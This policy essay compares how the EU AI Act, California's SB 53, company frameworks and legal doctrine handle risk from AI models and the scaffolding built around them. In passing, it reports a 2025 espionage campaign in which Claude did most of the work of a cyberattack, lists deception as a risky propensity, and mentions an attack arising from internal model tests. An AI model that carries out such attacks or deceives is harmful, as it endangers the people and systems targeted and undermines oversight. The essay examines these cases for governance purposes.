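Under the EU AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model below that threshold, it can also consider the model's autonomy, the tools it has access to, and how many users it has, so the classification can depend on more than the model itself.

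The safety chapter of the code of practice divides the sources of systemic risk in more detail, into capabilities, propensities, and a third group of affordances and other factors. Capabilities include offensive cyber skills, and propensities include a tendency to deceive. The third group includes access to tools and computing power, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and the number and motivation of potential attackers. In the terms used here, it covers affordances and much of the setting.

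The code lists the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance. This distinction is helpful because a model that can't operate a debugger gains nothing from having one, while a skilled model that lacks a debugger may become more dangerous when a customer connects one. A company that assesses ability and access separately can tell which case it is dealing with.

### Two exclusions in California's SB 53

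California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

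The last condition could leave out serious attacks. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude did most of the visible work, but human operators approved the main steps. If a similar attack caused $2 billion in damage, the developer's lawyers could argue that a few minutes of review counted as meaningful oversight and that this part of the definition therefore did not cover the attack.

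One exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This sets a baseline that, like OpenAI's, doesn't include what other AI models would provide, so a company can't defend its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answer.

The exclusion is harder to apply to a model that combines public information. Suppose a novice would need to find 40 papers, notice which three contain errors, and put the rest in the right order. Each fact is public, but the finished plan isn't available anywhere. If "substantially similar form" refers to the plan, the exclusion doesn't apply, but if it refers to the individual facts, the exclusion could cover nearly all the help that matters to a novice. The first reading fits the evidence on uplift better, because people can fail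 at a task even when all the information is online.

Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute, so an attacker's use of a scaffold doesn't by itself excuse the developer. In the earlier example, where a tool never succeeds without the model but the two together succeed 60% of the time, the model clearly makes a material contribution. The case is less clear if an attacker's toolkit already succeeds 85% of the time and the model raises this to 90%. The extra five percentage points could mean a great deal of harm, but the law doesn't specify how large a contribution must be to count as material.

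### Which changes require a new assessment

A threshold offers little protection if a company checks it once and the system then changes. OpenAI applies its framework again when it releases a new frontier model, builds an agent that substantially extends what AI can do, or finds an unexpectedly large improvement in an update. It also does this when it changes an existing model's deployment so much that the old reports no longer reasonably apply, for example by enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant features. An internal safety group decides unclear cases.

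Most of these triggers are OpenAI's own actions. It makes a softer commitment about better scaffolds that other people build, which is to follow new techniques and reassess "as needed". It treats every test result as a lower bound, which is consistent with the experiments on tools and budgets, but it sets no date or amount of improvement at which an old result expires.

The European code comes closer to the approach those experiments support. Signatories commit to updating their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. Examples include further training, additional tools, more computation per task, new uses or integrations, serious incidents, and better testing methods. They also generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The fixed interval is useful because a company may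 never learn that a customer has connected its model to a payroll database.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. Large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. One company could count a new scaffold while another counts only further training, and both could comply with the law.

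Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, compared the twelve frameworks with risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria. Under their approach, companies should update their safeguards when scaffolding improves, even if the model's capabilities stay the same. (OpenAI would say instead that better scaffolding can reveal capabilities that its tests missed. The two descriptions lead to the same advice.)

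The frameworks scored between 8% and 34% overall, with a median of 18%. For risk treatment, which includes monitoring after release, the median was 21%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54%. These categories are broad, so a low score doesn't show that a company ignores later enhancements. The scores also measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do.

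Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions. A commitment to retest "as appropriate" after a new scaffold appears is almost impossible to break. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A developer with a vague framework may therefore face less legal risk than one that makes precise promises.

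### Causes and legal responsibility

The court in the AlienChat case blamed the app's developers because the components they added had drawn out the obscene material. That finding is consistent with the model also being a cause, since no instructions could have elicited such text from a model unable to write it. The added components were also necessary, at least for the behaviour the court examined. As with the model and the tool in the earlier example, there is no natural way to divide the result between the two causes.

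Courts can ask who did something the law forbids, who could have foreseen the outcome and who could have prevented it, without calculating how much each component contributed to the capability. The app's developers chose the components and offered the product to the public, so it makes sense to hold them responsible even if most of the skill was in the model's parameters. A developer that released a model after ignoring clear warnings might also be legally responsible for an attack, even if somebody else's scaffold supplied much of the capability.

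Two privacy cases in Sun and colleagues also show that a legal remedy can apply to a different component from the one with the problem. In one, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added new disclosures to the system, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.

Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was separate from its database of faces. It continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law. The technology and its causal structure were the same everywhere, so the different outcomes are evidence about the laws but very weak evidence about which component caused the harm.

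### Regulating models, uses or developers

Lawmakers also have to decide what brings someone under a law. The best argument for regulating models is that a developer can test a model without safeguards before thousands of customers build on it. Those customers usually can't see the training data, remove the model's refusals, or detect a dangerous tendency that training produced. Rules for models also cover the weights, which are what a thief would copy.

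The best argument for regulating uses is that the harm often depends on facts the model's developer never sees, such as the link in a phishing email or AlienChat's added components. Rules about uses can also apply to someone who turns a harmless model into a harmful product, without restricting the model's other users.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that regulation of the most advanced AI should focus mainly on the large companies that develop it, rather than on models or their uses. Its case against regulating models begins with scaffolding, the software around a model. If a system's abilities and risks increasingly come from scaffolding and from the computation the system uses while running, the amount of computation used in training becomes a poor guide to danger.

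Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved when it had more time to reason, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that still beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. They add that hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model. The Hugging Face incident has since made that concern more concrete.

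Ball and Ramakrishnan object to the idea that the law should refer directly to dangerous capabilities instead of training computation. They argue that nobody yet agrees on how to measure these capabilities, and that part of the purpose of regulation is to find out. A law that applied only after a company discovered a dangerous capability would also give companies a reason not to look for one.

They are just as critical of regulating uses. Their example is a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. They argue it could have covered a small business advertising a job on social media. This objection is good against a very broad bill but weaker against a narrow rule, such as one for systems that can control a power station.

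Their alternative would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. Spending is easier to measure than capability, and a company would still be covered if it changed its training methods. Such a law could also address risks that don't come from any single model, including poor security and the interaction of several systems inside the company. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument because the attack came from an internal test of models that included an unreleased one, and a rule that applied only to released models or customers' uses would not have covered it.

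However, scaffolding is also a problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. Singer and colleagues used it to raise the number of successes from 3 to 37 without spending a billion dollars. If a small group can do the same with an open-weight model, a law that covers only large developers won't apply to the group that made the system dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want to abolish other rules, and many harmful uses are already crimes, but prosecution usually comes after the damage.

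Their argument is therefore stronger about which companies a law should cover than about what those companies should test. A large developer would still need to test its model with the best scaffolds an attacker could build, to learn what a small group could do after the model was released or stolen. SB 53 already combines some of these ideas. It covers developers whose models took more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, and adds heavier duties for those with annual revenues above $500 million.
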